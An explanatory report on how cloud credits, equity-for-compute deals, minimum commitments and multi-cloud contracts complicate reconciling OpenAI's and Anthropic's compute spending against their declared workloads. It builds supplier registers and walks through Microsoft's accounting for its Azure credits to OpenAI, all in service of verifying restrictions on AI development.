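# Cloud credits, equity-for-compute deals and multi-cloud contracts as obstacles to reconciling AI developers' spending

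## What a spending reconciliation compares, and why the form of payment matters

A spending reconciliation is a way of checking what an AI developer (a company that trains AI models) does with its computing. An examiner uses the developer's contracts and payments to add up the computing it acquired, then compares the total with the work the developer declares. If the developer acquired far more than its declared work would need, either the declaration is incomplete or the examiner has miscounted. Inspectors at a fuel depot similarly compare deliveries with sales plus the fuel left in the tanks.

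A spending reconciliation works because AI computing is expensive and somebody has to pay for it. But much of the payment is no longer in cash. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, get a good part of their computing from providers, such as Microsoft or Amazon, that also own shares in them. Credits, shares and promises of future purchases pass between the two sides along with cash. An examiner who divides dollars by a price per chip can therefore badly overestimate or underestimate a developer's computing.

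### What the check is for

Several proposals would allow some kinds of AI and forbid others. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should close off systems that combine high autonomy, wide generality and high capability, and steer developers toward "Tool AI" instead. *Keep the Future Human* allows such tools to be very powerful, as long as people stay closely involved in their important decisions and any autonomy they have comes with guaranteed limits. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

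Under a rule of this kind, a developer that wanted to train a forbidden agent would declare its tools, conceal the agent, and need chips for both. The purpose of the reconciliation is to find the chips used for the agent.

A spending reconciliation cannot find every covert project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Running eight of these chips for a year costs perhaps $140,000, which no examiner will notice in the accounts of a company that spends billions. Testing whether an idea still works at scale takes far more computing, so a covert project becomes visible at that stage.

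A spending reconciliation tests only whether a developer's declaration leaves anything out. Financial records cannot show whether a system is a tool or an agent, because an hour of chip time costs the same for either. Someone else has to inspect the declared work to confirm that it is what the developer claims.

### Delivered minus declared

The comparison fits on one line:

*Delivered chip-hours − declared chip-hours = unexplained remainder*

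A chip-hour is one AI chip available to the developer for one hour. The unit is crude because an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one, so the examiner has to convert everything to one chip type. But the industry usually bills in chip-hours, so the examiner can use them to connect an invoice to a machine. Declared chip-hours are the chip-hours that the declared workloads account for.

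Researchers who study how to verify rules on AI call the wider exercise compute accounting. Earlier authors used the term for estimating how much computing a customer used on a particular cluster. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, extend it to comparing "sources of compute" with "uses of compute" to confirm that legitimate work accounts for nearly all of the supply. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a three-step procedure in which a data center's operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, outsiders verify the registry, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

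The declared side needs a calculation, because a developer may report operations (the arithmetic steps a model's training required) instead of hours. One of the methods that Baker and colleagues set out is

*chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)*

where utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that the workload achieves. Take a declared training run of 10²⁵ operations on H100s. At its peak an H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, or 7.2 × 10¹⁸ an hour. Baker and colleagues note that training commonly reaches about 50% utilization, which gives 2.8 million chip-hours for the run. If the developer's engineers only managed 35%, the same run took 4 million, and an examiner who assumed 50% would find a remainder of 1.2 million chip-hours with nothing hidden behind it.

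Baker and colleagues would have the examiner assume high utilization. Assuming low utilization overstates the hours the declared work took, and a developer with efficient software could use the difference for something else. Assuming high utilization causes false alarms against honest developers, so unexplained hours are a reason to ask questions but do not prove anything by themselves.

Even a small remainder could hide a large-scale AI project. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as thousands of high-end chips running for multiple months. Two thousand chips running for three months provide about 4.4 million chip-hours, which is 0.25% of a year's supply for a developer with 200,000 chips. To detect a project of that size, the examiner would need to know the delivered total very precisely, and errors from the form of payment are often far larger than 0.25%.

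### Where financial records fit

Financial monitoring plays a minor part in most verification proposals. Baker and colleagues list financial audits among fifteen supplementary mechanisms that are limited in scope or that a determined cheater could evade. They note that documents can be forged, though this is harder when employees can safely report it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) names shell corporations as the obvious way to escape financial monitoring.

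The stronger methods rely on the hardware itself. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current a chip drew and trained a detector on permitted work alone. The detector caught all 188 episodes in which hidden training shared the chip with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing a second processor in with each chip to prove facts about the chip's use, such as how much computing went into a model.

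These methods all need a chip that the examiner already knows about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording all traffic into and out of a data center, explicitly leaves undeclared computing outside its scope. Financial records are quite good evidence that a developer had a chip, though poor evidence of what the chip did. For example, an accountant can find a rental contract with a provider missing from the declaration, which a current sensor would not detect.

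### One contract, five amounts

For any one contract, the question "How much computing did the developer buy?" has at least five answers. In an invented example, a developer signs a one-year contract for $10 million of computing at $2 per chip-hour, or 5 million chip-hours. The provider opens its data center late and makes only 4.5 million chip-hours available by the end of the year. The developer's programs use 4 million of those. The provider invoices $9 million for the chip-hours it made available. The developer covers $3 million of this with a credit from the provider, pays $4.5 million in cash, and puts off paying the remaining $1.5 million until January.

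| Amount | Meaning | In the example | In chip-hours at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | what the contract promises | $10 million | 5 million |
| Billed | what the provider invoices | $9 million | 4.5 million |
| Paid | what the developer settles within the year | $7.5 million, of which $4.5 million is cash | 3.75 million, or 2.25 million from cash alone |
| Delivered | what the provider makes available | | 4.5 million |
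| Used | what the developer's programs actually run | | 4 million |

If the developer honestly declares 4 million chip-hours of work, the true remainder is half a million, all of it idle time. An examiner who starts from the committed sum gets a remainder of 1 million. One who starts from cash gets minus 1.75 million, which would mean the developer used more computing than it received. That is impossible, so the examiner can tell that a source of computing is missing from the list.

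The dangerous case is a developer that knows what the examiner will check. Suppose it declares only 2.25 million chip-hours of work. Its cash spending then matches its declaration exactly, even though half of the delivered computing is undeclared. That undeclared half, also 2.25 million chip-hours, is most of what the 10²⁵-operation training run would need.

All five amounts agree when a developer pays cash, at a known price, for only what it uses, as when it rents chips by the hour on a credit card. The known price lets the examiner convert dollars into chip-hours, paying cash makes the payment match the bill, and paying only for use means that nobody promises, reserves or wastes anything extra. If any of these conditions is missing, the amounts diverge.

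### Paying without cash, and paying for nothing

A **cloud credit** is a right to a stated dollar amount of a provider's services, which the developer spends instead of cash. A provider may give credits away as a promotion or provide them as an investment in the developer. Credits never appear on a bank statement as payment for computing, and the same dollar value can buy different amounts of it. A $3 million credit buys 1.5 million chip-hours at the developer's negotiated price of $2 per chip-hour, but only 750,000 at a list price of $4.

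A **minimum commitment**, or take-or-pay clause, can cause the opposite error, an overestimate of compute. The developer owes a set minimum over the contract whether or not it uses the capacity. If the provider in the example instead bills by use, with a $10 million minimum, and the developer uses only 4 million chip-hours, it owes $8 million for those hours plus a $2 million shortfall payment, known as a true-up. Dividing the $10 million total by the price of $2 per chip-hour gives 5 million chip-hours, 1 million more than the developer used.

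In an **equity-for-compute deal**, shares or claims on shares pay for computing, finance it or lower its price. These deals often use convertible notes or warrants. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. If a developer gives a provider a convertible note in exchange for computing and the note converts, the developer never pays cash for that computing. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price before a certain date, and if that price is one cent, the warrant is close to a gift of shares. A developer that gives warrants to its provider pays more than the invoiced amount, while a developer that receives warrants from a chip supplier gets something like a rebate, so its real price is lower than the invoiced price.

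Two more arrangements hide computing without changing its price. With a **set-off**, two companies that owe each other money cancel the debts and pay only the difference. If the provider owes the developer $4 million for the use of its models and the developer owes $9 million for computing, the developer pays only $5 million. A **special purpose vehicle** is a company created for one transaction, here usually to buy chips with borrowed money and lease them out. The chips and the debt appear in the vehicle's accounts, so an examiner who searches the developer's books for chip purchases will find a lease or service contract instead.

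Accrual accounting solves part of this problem. Cash accounting records a transaction when money moves, while accrual accounting, which large companies use for their published profits, records a cost when the company receives the service. In the example, cash accounts show $4.5 million for the year. Accrual accounts ordinarily show the full $9 million, including the credit and the unpaid December bill, so the accrual figure leads to the right number of delivered chip-hours.

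A company's reported costs don't always show how much compute it used. It may record no cost at all for promotional credits. Under US accounting rules, a company generally reports the same cost every year for a rental that counts as an operating lease, even if the payments rise. Dividing that cost by the current price therefore gives the wrong amount of compute in nearly every year of the contract.

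### Three examiners

How fully anyone can reconcile these figures depends on the records they hold. An outside analyst has public filings, press releases and news reports, which mostly give committed amounts. A US-listed provider reports the total value of its signed but undelivered contracts, usually as one sum covering many customers. It rarely reports the price per chip-hour or when a particular data center opened. For the small contract, the analyst would see the $10 million, if anything, and would do better to report a range than a single number.

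An auditor with access to the developer's books can see its contracts, invoices, credit balances and bank statements, and the agreements behind every note and warrant. These records are enough to establish what the developer committed to spend, what it owed and what it paid. It is harder to establish how much computing was delivered, because invoices show what the provider charged for, and the evidence of use comes from the systems of the developer being audited. The books may also omit computing that an affiliate or partner pays for.

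An authority with access to cloud providers' records can see directly what compute was delivered and used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes "compute provisioning audits" of cloud companies, which would use billing records, usage measurements and logs of which customer had which chips to check each customer's jobs against the chip-hours billed. Avellar and Grunewald expect evaders to spread work over several providers, so one provider's records would not be enough. A provider with a large stake in the developer is also hardly a neutral source.

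Some authorities can also see bank transfers, and Scher suggests that intelligence services could use financial data to spot rentals of AI chips. Bank records would show the $4.5 million in the example but not the credit, which never passes through a bank. The provider's logs would show all 4.5 million chip-hours and that the chips sat idle for half a million of them.

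## List every supplier and contract

An examiner first lists everyone who supplies the developer with computing, whatever records are available, in a register with one row for each contract. Every later step of the reconciliation starts from this register. If a supplier is missing, its chip-hours never enter the delivered total, and the developer could run anything on them without leaving an unexplained remainder. If the same capacity appears twice, the total is too high and an honest developer seems to be hiding work.

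Each row of the list gives the supplier, the date, the amount, the term, how binding the deal is, and whether the supplier also invests in the developer. A supplier's stake can affect both the price and how far the examiner can trust the supplier's logs.

### Which sources to trust

The examiner is in a very different position with Anthropic than with OpenAI. Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public, in its *Form S-1* (2026) on October 26, 2026. It amended the document three times, most recently in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026). Its shares began trading on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and as a listed company it now has to report every quarter.

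OpenAI confidentially submitted a prospectus on June 8, according to Ghaffary and Lipschultz's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* (2026). PitchBook's *Waiting for $1 Trillion* (2026) reports that the company has since moved its listing from September 2026 to 2027. No public version of the prospectus had appeared by early December 2026, so an outside analyst has to piece together OpenAI's contracts from its suppliers' filings, announcements and the press.

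Prospectuses and quarterly reports are the strongest evidence. A company that misstates its obligations in them risks lawsuits and penalties, so it tends to give the minimum it owes and spell out the conditions. Companies can still leave a lot out of filings, because they judge which contracts are important enough to describe. Accounting rules also let a company report a customer that brings in a tenth of its sales without naming that customer.

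Company announcements come second. They name partners readily, but they often give the most impressive version of a deal, or no price at all. When Anthropic (2026) announced its agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom in April, it promised "multiple gigawatts" of capacity from 2027 and gave no dollar figure. (A gigawatt is a measure of electric power, and the industry uses it for the size of data centers.)

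Press reports come last because many rely on a single unnamed source, though some are more reliable. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. The accounts show total costs of $34 billion, about half of it paid to Microsoft.

It helps to rank sources separately for each cell of the register, because the best source for the sum may not give the name. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt behind chips that Anthropic leases. It called the beneficiary "a customer" in its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator, but named Anthropic in its press release about the same financing. The examiner should take the sum from the filing and the name from the release.

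### OpenAI's suppliers

The table lists OpenAI's main supply deals as the companies announced them in 2025 and early 2026, except where a cell gives another source. The 27% figure for Microsoft's share of OpenAI's for-profit arm comes from *OpenAI Joins IPO Race With Confidential Filing*, and the yearly figure for Oracle comes from PitchBook's *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026).

| Supplier | Date | Sum | Term | Binding or merely announced | Does the supplier invest in OpenAI? |
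|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion | not published | binding | yes, 27% |
| Oracle | July 2025 | about $300 billion, or $60 billion a year (press reports) | about five years from 2027 | binding | no |
| CoreWeave | March, May and September 2025 | up to $22.4 billion | orders end between 2029 and 2031 | binding, and filed by CoreWeave | no, but OpenAI received CoreWeave shares |
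| Amazon | November 2025 and February 2026 | $38 billion, then a further $100 billion | seven years, then eight | binding | yes, up to $50 billion |
| Cerebras | January 2026 | more than $10 billion, later more than $20 billion in Cerebras' prospectus | through 2028 | binding | no, but OpenAI holds warrants on Cerebras shares |
| Google | June 2025 | not published | not published | press report | no |
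| AMD | October 2025 | none given (6 gigawatts) | from late 2026 | signed, with purchases in stages | no, but OpenAI holds warrants on AMD shares |
| Nvidia | September 2025 | none given (at least 10 gigawatts) | from late 2026 | letter of intent | yes, $30 billion announced in February 2026 |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | none given (10 gigawatts) | late 2026 to 2029 | term sheet | no |

Letters of intent and term sheets mostly record what two companies hope to agree on later. They belong in the register because the deal may go ahead, but they should not count toward the total until a contract replaces them.

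Headline totals for OpenAI combine contracts that have a price with deals announced only in gigawatts. PitchBook puts OpenAI's infrastructure obligations at over $1.15 trillion across seven suppliers, and PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts them at about $1.2 trillion. The published or reported prices for Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon add up to about $610 billion, or $710 billion with Amazon's February expansion. The remaining $440 billion to $540 billion of the $1.15 trillion must therefore belong to Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, whose announcements gave gigawatts and no purchase price, so someone must have converted power into dollars. An examiner who divided the $1.15 trillion by a price per chip-hour to estimate computing capacity would be relying partly on a figure that was itself estimated from capacity.

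Stargate is OpenAI's name for its data-center program. Oracle supplies much of it, so a separate $500 billion row for Stargate would count Oracle's contract twice.

### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic's register is longer and has better sources. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft from the November 2 amendment. The SpaceX sum comes from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and the conditions on the smaller suppliers come from *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A dash marks a cell the examiner would still have to fill in from the contract.

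| Supplier | Date | Sum | Term | Binding or merely announced | Does the supplier invest in Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud hosting | March 2026, amended through October | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | binding minimum | yes, and it also lends |
| Google, more of its TPU chips | — | $125–150 billion (estimate) | 2028 to 2031 | in the prospectus, but outside its table of obligations | as above |
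| Amazon | April 2026 | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | binding minimum | yes, $18 billion so far |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | binding, except for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver | yes, up to $5 billion |
| SpaceX's AI division | May to October 2026 | up to $120.5 billion | through 2029 | binding, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice | none reported |
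| Broadcom | by May 2026 | $63 billion (press report) | by 2027 | press report | lends up to $42 billion |
| Lambda | — | at least $34.9 billion | — | conditional on Lambda leasing a site | none reported |
| Nscale | — | — | — | conditional on Nscale's financing | none reported |
| AMD | — | — | — | conditional on price and financing terms | none reported |
| CoreWeave | April 2026 | about $6.8 billion | several years | company announcement | none reported |
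| Akamai | 2026 | about $11.6 billion | — | filed by Akamai | none reported |
| TeraWulf, site and power | July 2026 | — (401 megawatts) | 20 years | filed by TeraWulf | none reported |
| Volta Infra, Norway | — | $10 billion | six years | press report | none reported |

Several entries come from outside the prospectus. The Broadcom sum is from Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026), and the Volta Infra deal is from Forkast. Amazon's $18 billion is from its own quarterly report, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The Broadcom loan consists of notes that Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found among the contracts attached to the prospectus. Converge Digest adds Fluidstack, which builds data centers for Anthropic.

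A prospectus lets the examiner check earlier figures. For Amazon, Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported more than $100 billion over a decade, close to the filed minimum of $110 billion. Microsoft's figure rose by half, from the $30 billion that *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists for November 2025 to $44.9 billion. SpaceX's nearly tripled in five months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), published in May, reported a price of $1.25 billion a month, before the two companies signed further agreements. An examiner who stopped updating the register in May would have missed most of the SpaceX capacity.

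The total has also changed, partly because people have counted different things. Forlini calculated $542–567 billion from the October filing. A week later the figure was $895.4 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The November 10 amendment raised it to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

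Leases probably explain most of the jump in the first week. Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by June 30 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Adding those to Forlini's total gives $863–888 billion. The dates do not quite match, so this is only a plausible explanation. The examiner should at least record which version of the prospectus each sum came from.

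Signed commitments in a prospectus are not always firm. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, depends on conditions such as a supplier finding financing, or on contracts that one side can still end. Of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic expected to pay in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, only $4.3 billion was conditional, according to Cape Fear Advisors. An examiner can therefore nearly ignore the conditional contracts when checking 2027, but not when projecting Anthropic's computing in 2030.

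### Three figures for Google

Sources for the Google entry disagree on the size of Anthropic's commitment. In May 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, based on one person with knowledge of the matter, that Anthropic had committed $200 billion over five years. The October prospectus reportedly put the minimum at about $114.5 billion, and the November 2 amendment put it at $121.3 billion.

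The second and third figures are easy to reconcile, since Google and Anthropic kept amending the hosting contract through October and a rise of $6.8 billion is unsurprising. The $200 billion is harder to reconcile. The three figures probably don't all describe the same thing, so its weaker source isn't enough reason for the examiner to reject it.

The filed hosting minimum covers seven years and four months and excludes a further $125–150 billion of Google chip capacity described in the prospectus. If the reported $200 billion covers both agreements for the five years from April 2026, and Anthropic pays evenly over each contract, the hosting minimum accounts for $16.5 billion a year, or $83 billion over the five years. If Anthropic pays for the extra chips during 2028–2031, 39 of those 48 months fall before April 2031, which adds $102–122 billion. The total is $184–205 billion, a range that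 includes the reported figure.

This doesn't settle the matter. If the extra capacity starts between 2028 and 2031, as Forlini says, many of the payments would fall after the five years and the sum would be too low. Reuters mentions a deal signed in April, but the hosting contract dates from March. The $200 billion might also have been Anthropic's expected spending, which can be well above a minimum.

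The examiner can fill in the register without answering this question. The $121.3 billion is entered as binding, the $125–150 billion goes on its own row as an estimate, and the $200 billion is kept as a note. Giving each figure a row and adding them up would be a serious mistake, because it would credit Anthropic with $446–471 billion of computing from Google.

### Searching for missing suppliers

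A register built only from the developer's own list omits anything the developer left out. Checking it for completeness therefore means searching every known supplier's filings for the developer's name, and the developer's filings for the name of every company that claims to supply it.

The SEC's full-text search makes the first half fairly quick. A search for Anthropic returned 999 filings between January 1 and July 17, 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Most came from investment funds that own Anthropic shares, so the examiner can set those aside and read the suppliers' quarterly reports, prospectuses and notices of major events. Those would lead the examiner to TeraWulf's lease, which TeraWulf disclosed months before Anthropic published anything about it.

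An examiner who searches only company filings can miss a supplier. On April 10, 2026, CoreWeave issued a press release announcing a multi-year agreement with Anthropic, reported at $6.8 billion, but a full-text search in July of CoreWeave's 2026 filings found no mention of Anthropic. The examiner should therefore check press releases too, and mark the CoreWeave row as announced but not filed, which makes it one of the first contracts to request.

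Some filings report a customer's spending without naming the customer. SpaceX reported that an unnamed "Customer B" accounted for 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or $5.028 billion. Anthropic reported buying $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the same quarter and did not name the seller. Bloomberg has reported that Customer B is Anthropic, though Cape Fear Advisors points out that neither company makes the connection in its filing. Matching amounts this way works best for a supplier with a few very large customers. It would not work for Google's backlog, where Anthropic's contract is one part of a total in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

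A supplier's name can also differ between the developer's filings and its own. Anthropic's prospectus refers to SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX, but SpaceX is the company that files. The examiner should search for parent companies and subsidiaries as well.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, ran most of this test on Anthropic in November. It compared the prospectus with everything Anthropic's suppliers, investors and hosts had filed in 2026, and found eighteen relationships:

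| Who names the relationship | Number |
|---|---|
| both sides | 4 |
| only Anthropic | 8 |
| only the other company | 4 |
| neither | 2 |

Anthropic and four of its suppliers, Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX, name each other. Some other suppliers, including Akamai, name Anthropic without being named in return. Akamai's filings record a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, which Anthropic's prospectus never mentions. Anthropic's total may still include the money, since a company can count a contract without naming the supplier. The commitment is only 1.3% of that total, so Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably have thought it too small to describe. But it is very large for a reconciliation. If all of it went on chips at $2 per chip-hour, it would buy 5.8 billion chip-hours, over a thousand times the 4.4 million that two thousand chips provide in three months.

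We can use the same counts to roughly estimate how many relationships are still missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. Here the first catch is the twelve relationships in Anthropic's prospectus, and the second is the eight in the other companies' filings. Half of those eight also appear in the prospectus, which suggests that it names about half of all relationships. The total would then be 24, six more than Cape Fear Advisors found.

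The estimate assumes that the two sides decide independently whom to name, but they don't. Both are likely to name the biggest deals, which biases the estimate of 24 downward. A small supplier has to report a contract that Anthropic can treat as minor, which biases it upward. The calculation is a decent reason to keep looking, but it doesn't reliably show how many more there are.

### What stays off the register

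Some rows cover different parts of the same computing. TeraWulf leases Anthropic a site with electricity, and somebody else has to supply the chips. A special purpose vehicle bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic, and that deal appears in the filings of four companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes how Broadcom and Google agree to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic or Fluidstack stops paying, which lowers the cost of borrowing although neither Broadcom nor Google lends the money. Such a guarantee provides no chip-hours. The examiner should mark every row as chips, building, complete cloud service or financing, and convert only the rows that include chips. The published sums alone often don't show which rows those are.

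The register also lists only committed sums, so the examiner still needs delivery records to learn how many chips of each type Anthropic had in a given month.

The completeness test depends on at least one side disclosing the deal. It works against ordinary confidentiality, where one company stays silent but the other has a reason to disclose the deal. If a developer used a shell company to rent chips from a private firm that makes no public filings, neither half of the search would find the deal, and the register would wrongly look complete.

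## Separate credits from cash: Microsoft and OpenAI

Once the register lists every contract, the examiner must work out how the developer paid each bill. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is a good place to start because Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, received about half of its spending in 2025, and reportedly made part of its investment in credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Counting only OpenAI's cash would miss the computing bought with those credits, but adding the credits to OpenAI's reported costs would probably count that computing twice.

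### The partnership since 2019

Microsoft and OpenAI have been partners since 2019, and Microsoft has committed a total of $13.0 billion to OpenAI. For most of that time OpenAI ran mainly on Azure. OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue under a separate agreement, so its Azure bill is the only part of its payments to Microsoft that buys chip-hours.

The two companies revised their agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI (2025) put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim new computing business before OpenAI went to other providers. OpenAI would still pay Microsoft a share of its revenue, but over a longer period.

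OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment in April 2026. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud, would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI could now serve its products on any cloud.

These changes affect the reconciliation because OpenAI can owe Microsoft large sums unrelated to chips. If it earns revenue in 2026 and pays Microsoft's share in 2029, it owes that share for three years, in addition to its unpaid Azure bills.

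### One credit dollar in two sets of accounts

A company publishes three main financial statements. The income statement lists its revenue and costs over a period, and the balance sheet lists what it owns and owes on one date. The cash flow statement lists the cash that came in and went out over a period, divided into operations, investing and financing.

Suppose Microsoft invests one dollar in OpenAI as an Azure credit, and OpenAI later spends the credit on training a model. Neither company has published how it records such a credit, so this table follows the usual treatment under US accounting rules. It leaves out Microsoft's cost of running the servers.

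| Event | Microsoft's accounts | OpenAI's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft grants the credit in return for a stake | Balance sheet: investment up $1, Azure services owed up $1. Income statement: nothing. Cash flow statement: nothing | Balance sheet: prepaid Azure services up $1, investors' claims up $1. Income statement: nothing. Cash flow statement: nothing |
| OpenAI spends the credit | Income statement: revenue up $1. Balance sheet: services owed down $1. Cash flow statement: profit is $1 higher, and an adjustment removes the $1 | Income statement: research cost up $1. Balance sheet: prepaid services down $1. Cash flow statement: the loss is $1 larger, and an adjustment adds the $1 back |
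| Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's loss | Income statement: other expense of about 25 cents. Balance sheet: investment down 25 cents. Cash flow statement: an adjustment adds the 25 cents back | Nothing |

If Microsoft had invested cash instead of credits, both companies' income statements would look the same. Microsoft would record each dollar as an investing outflow and then an operating inflow, while OpenAI would record it as a financing inflow and then an operating outflow. om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* describes the investment as cash that leaves Microsoft and returns as cloud revenue. An examiner therefore needs the cash flow statements to tell a credit from a cash investment.

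Credits barely appear in the cash flow statement, but US rules require a company to disclose significant noncash investing and financing transactions, either beside the statement or in a note. In OpenAI's accounts, this disclosure would be a line for interests issued in exchange for cloud services. It would show the amount Microsoft granted that year, which can differ from the amount OpenAI spent.

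Microsoft might also record each credit dollar only when OpenAI spends it. Microsoft's balance sheet would then have no entry for the grant, and the examiner could find the unspent credits only in the contract.

### The equity method

The 25 cents in the table comes from the equity method, which US accounting rules prescribe for an investor that has significant influence over a company without controlling it. The investor records its stake as a single asset, rather than adding the company's sales and debts to its own. It raises or lowers the value of that asset by its share of the company's profits and losses.

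Microsoft calculates its share of OpenAI's results using "hypothetical liquidation at book value", according to its annual report for the year to June 2026. It works out what it would receive if OpenAI handed out its net assets at the values in its books, and records the change in that amount as income or loss. It uses this method instead of multiplying OpenAI's loss by its percentage because its rights in a liquidation differ from its share of ownership, so 25 cents is only a rough guide.

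This makes it risky to estimate OpenAI's costs from Microsoft's accounts. In the quarter to September 2025, losses from OpenAI cut Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion, according to Microsoft's earnings release. The loss in the title of Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* matches $3.1 billion divided by 27%, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. But the $3.1 billion is an after-tax figure, and the 27% stake dates from the restructuring a month after the quarter ended. The hypothetical liquidation also need not follow a fixed percentage.

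The value of Microsoft's investment is also a poor guide to credits. Its equity-method investments, which include OpenAI, doubled from $6.0 billion to $12.0 billion in the year to June 2026. That year Microsoft recorded $6.5 billion of net gains on OpenAI, mostly a dilution gain from the restructuring. Microsoft's percentage stake fell, but its share of OpenAI's net assets rose in value. An examiner who treated the $6.0 billion increase as new credits would therefore count computing that was never provided.

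### What Microsoft discloses about funding

Microsoft reports how much of its $13.0 billion commitment it has provided. Windows Central quoted the figure as $11.6 billion at the end of September 2025, and Game Industry Library gave it as $11.7 billion at the end of December. It reached $11.8 billion in March 2026 and $11.9 billion in June.

The note with the June figure doesn't split it between cash and credits, or specify whether a credit counts as funded when Microsoft grants it or when OpenAI spends it. If credits count when spent, OpenAI used at most $0.3 billion of investment credits in the nine months to June 2026. If they count when granted, OpenAI could have been spending credits granted earlier, and the note gives no balance for any such credits.

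The cash flow statement in the same report has no line for credits either. Microsoft discloses another non-cash item in its notes, $26.7 billion of property and equipment that it had bought but not yet paid for. A similar disclosure for Azure credits would answer most of the examiner's questions.

The sales figures are more useful. Because Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, it has to treat OpenAI as a related party and disclose their dealings. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the revenue was $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. At that rate, the $1.1 billion of its investment that Microsoft had still to provide in June would equal about ten days of revenue from OpenAI.

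Revenue is the right figure to start from, since it should include Azure services whether OpenAI paid in cash or credits. But the $24.1 billion also includes the revenue share, which Microsoft doesn't report separately. The examiner has to subtract that share before dividing by a price per chip-hour.

### The leaked figures

Microsoft's disclosures cover OpenAI's total bill but don't split it between training models and inference (running trained models to produce answers). The best public evidence on the split is Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* (November 2025), which published quarterly figures from leaked internal documents. Dividing the revenue share that OpenAI paid Microsoft by 20% gives a minimum OpenAI revenue of $2.47 billion for 2024 and $4.33 billion for the first nine months of 2025.

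| $ billion | Inference on Azure, 2024 | Inference on Azure, 2025 | Revenue share to Microsoft, 2024 | Revenue share to Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 0.547 | 2.075 | 0.077 | 0.206 |
| April to June | 0.748 | 2.947 | 0.110 | 0.248 |
| July to September | 1.005 | 3.648 | 0.139 | 0.411 |
| October to December | 1.467 | not in the leak | 0.168 | not in the leak |
| **Total** | **3.77** | **8.67** | **0.494** | **0.866** |

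Zitron discussed the data with a Financial Times reporter before publishing it, and Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment to the newspaper. Zitron later added that the figures use accrual accounting. The documents contained no training costs. Zitron also admitted being unable to reconcile the figures with earlier press reports, which had put inference costs at $2 billion in 2024 and implied much higher revenue than the leak does.

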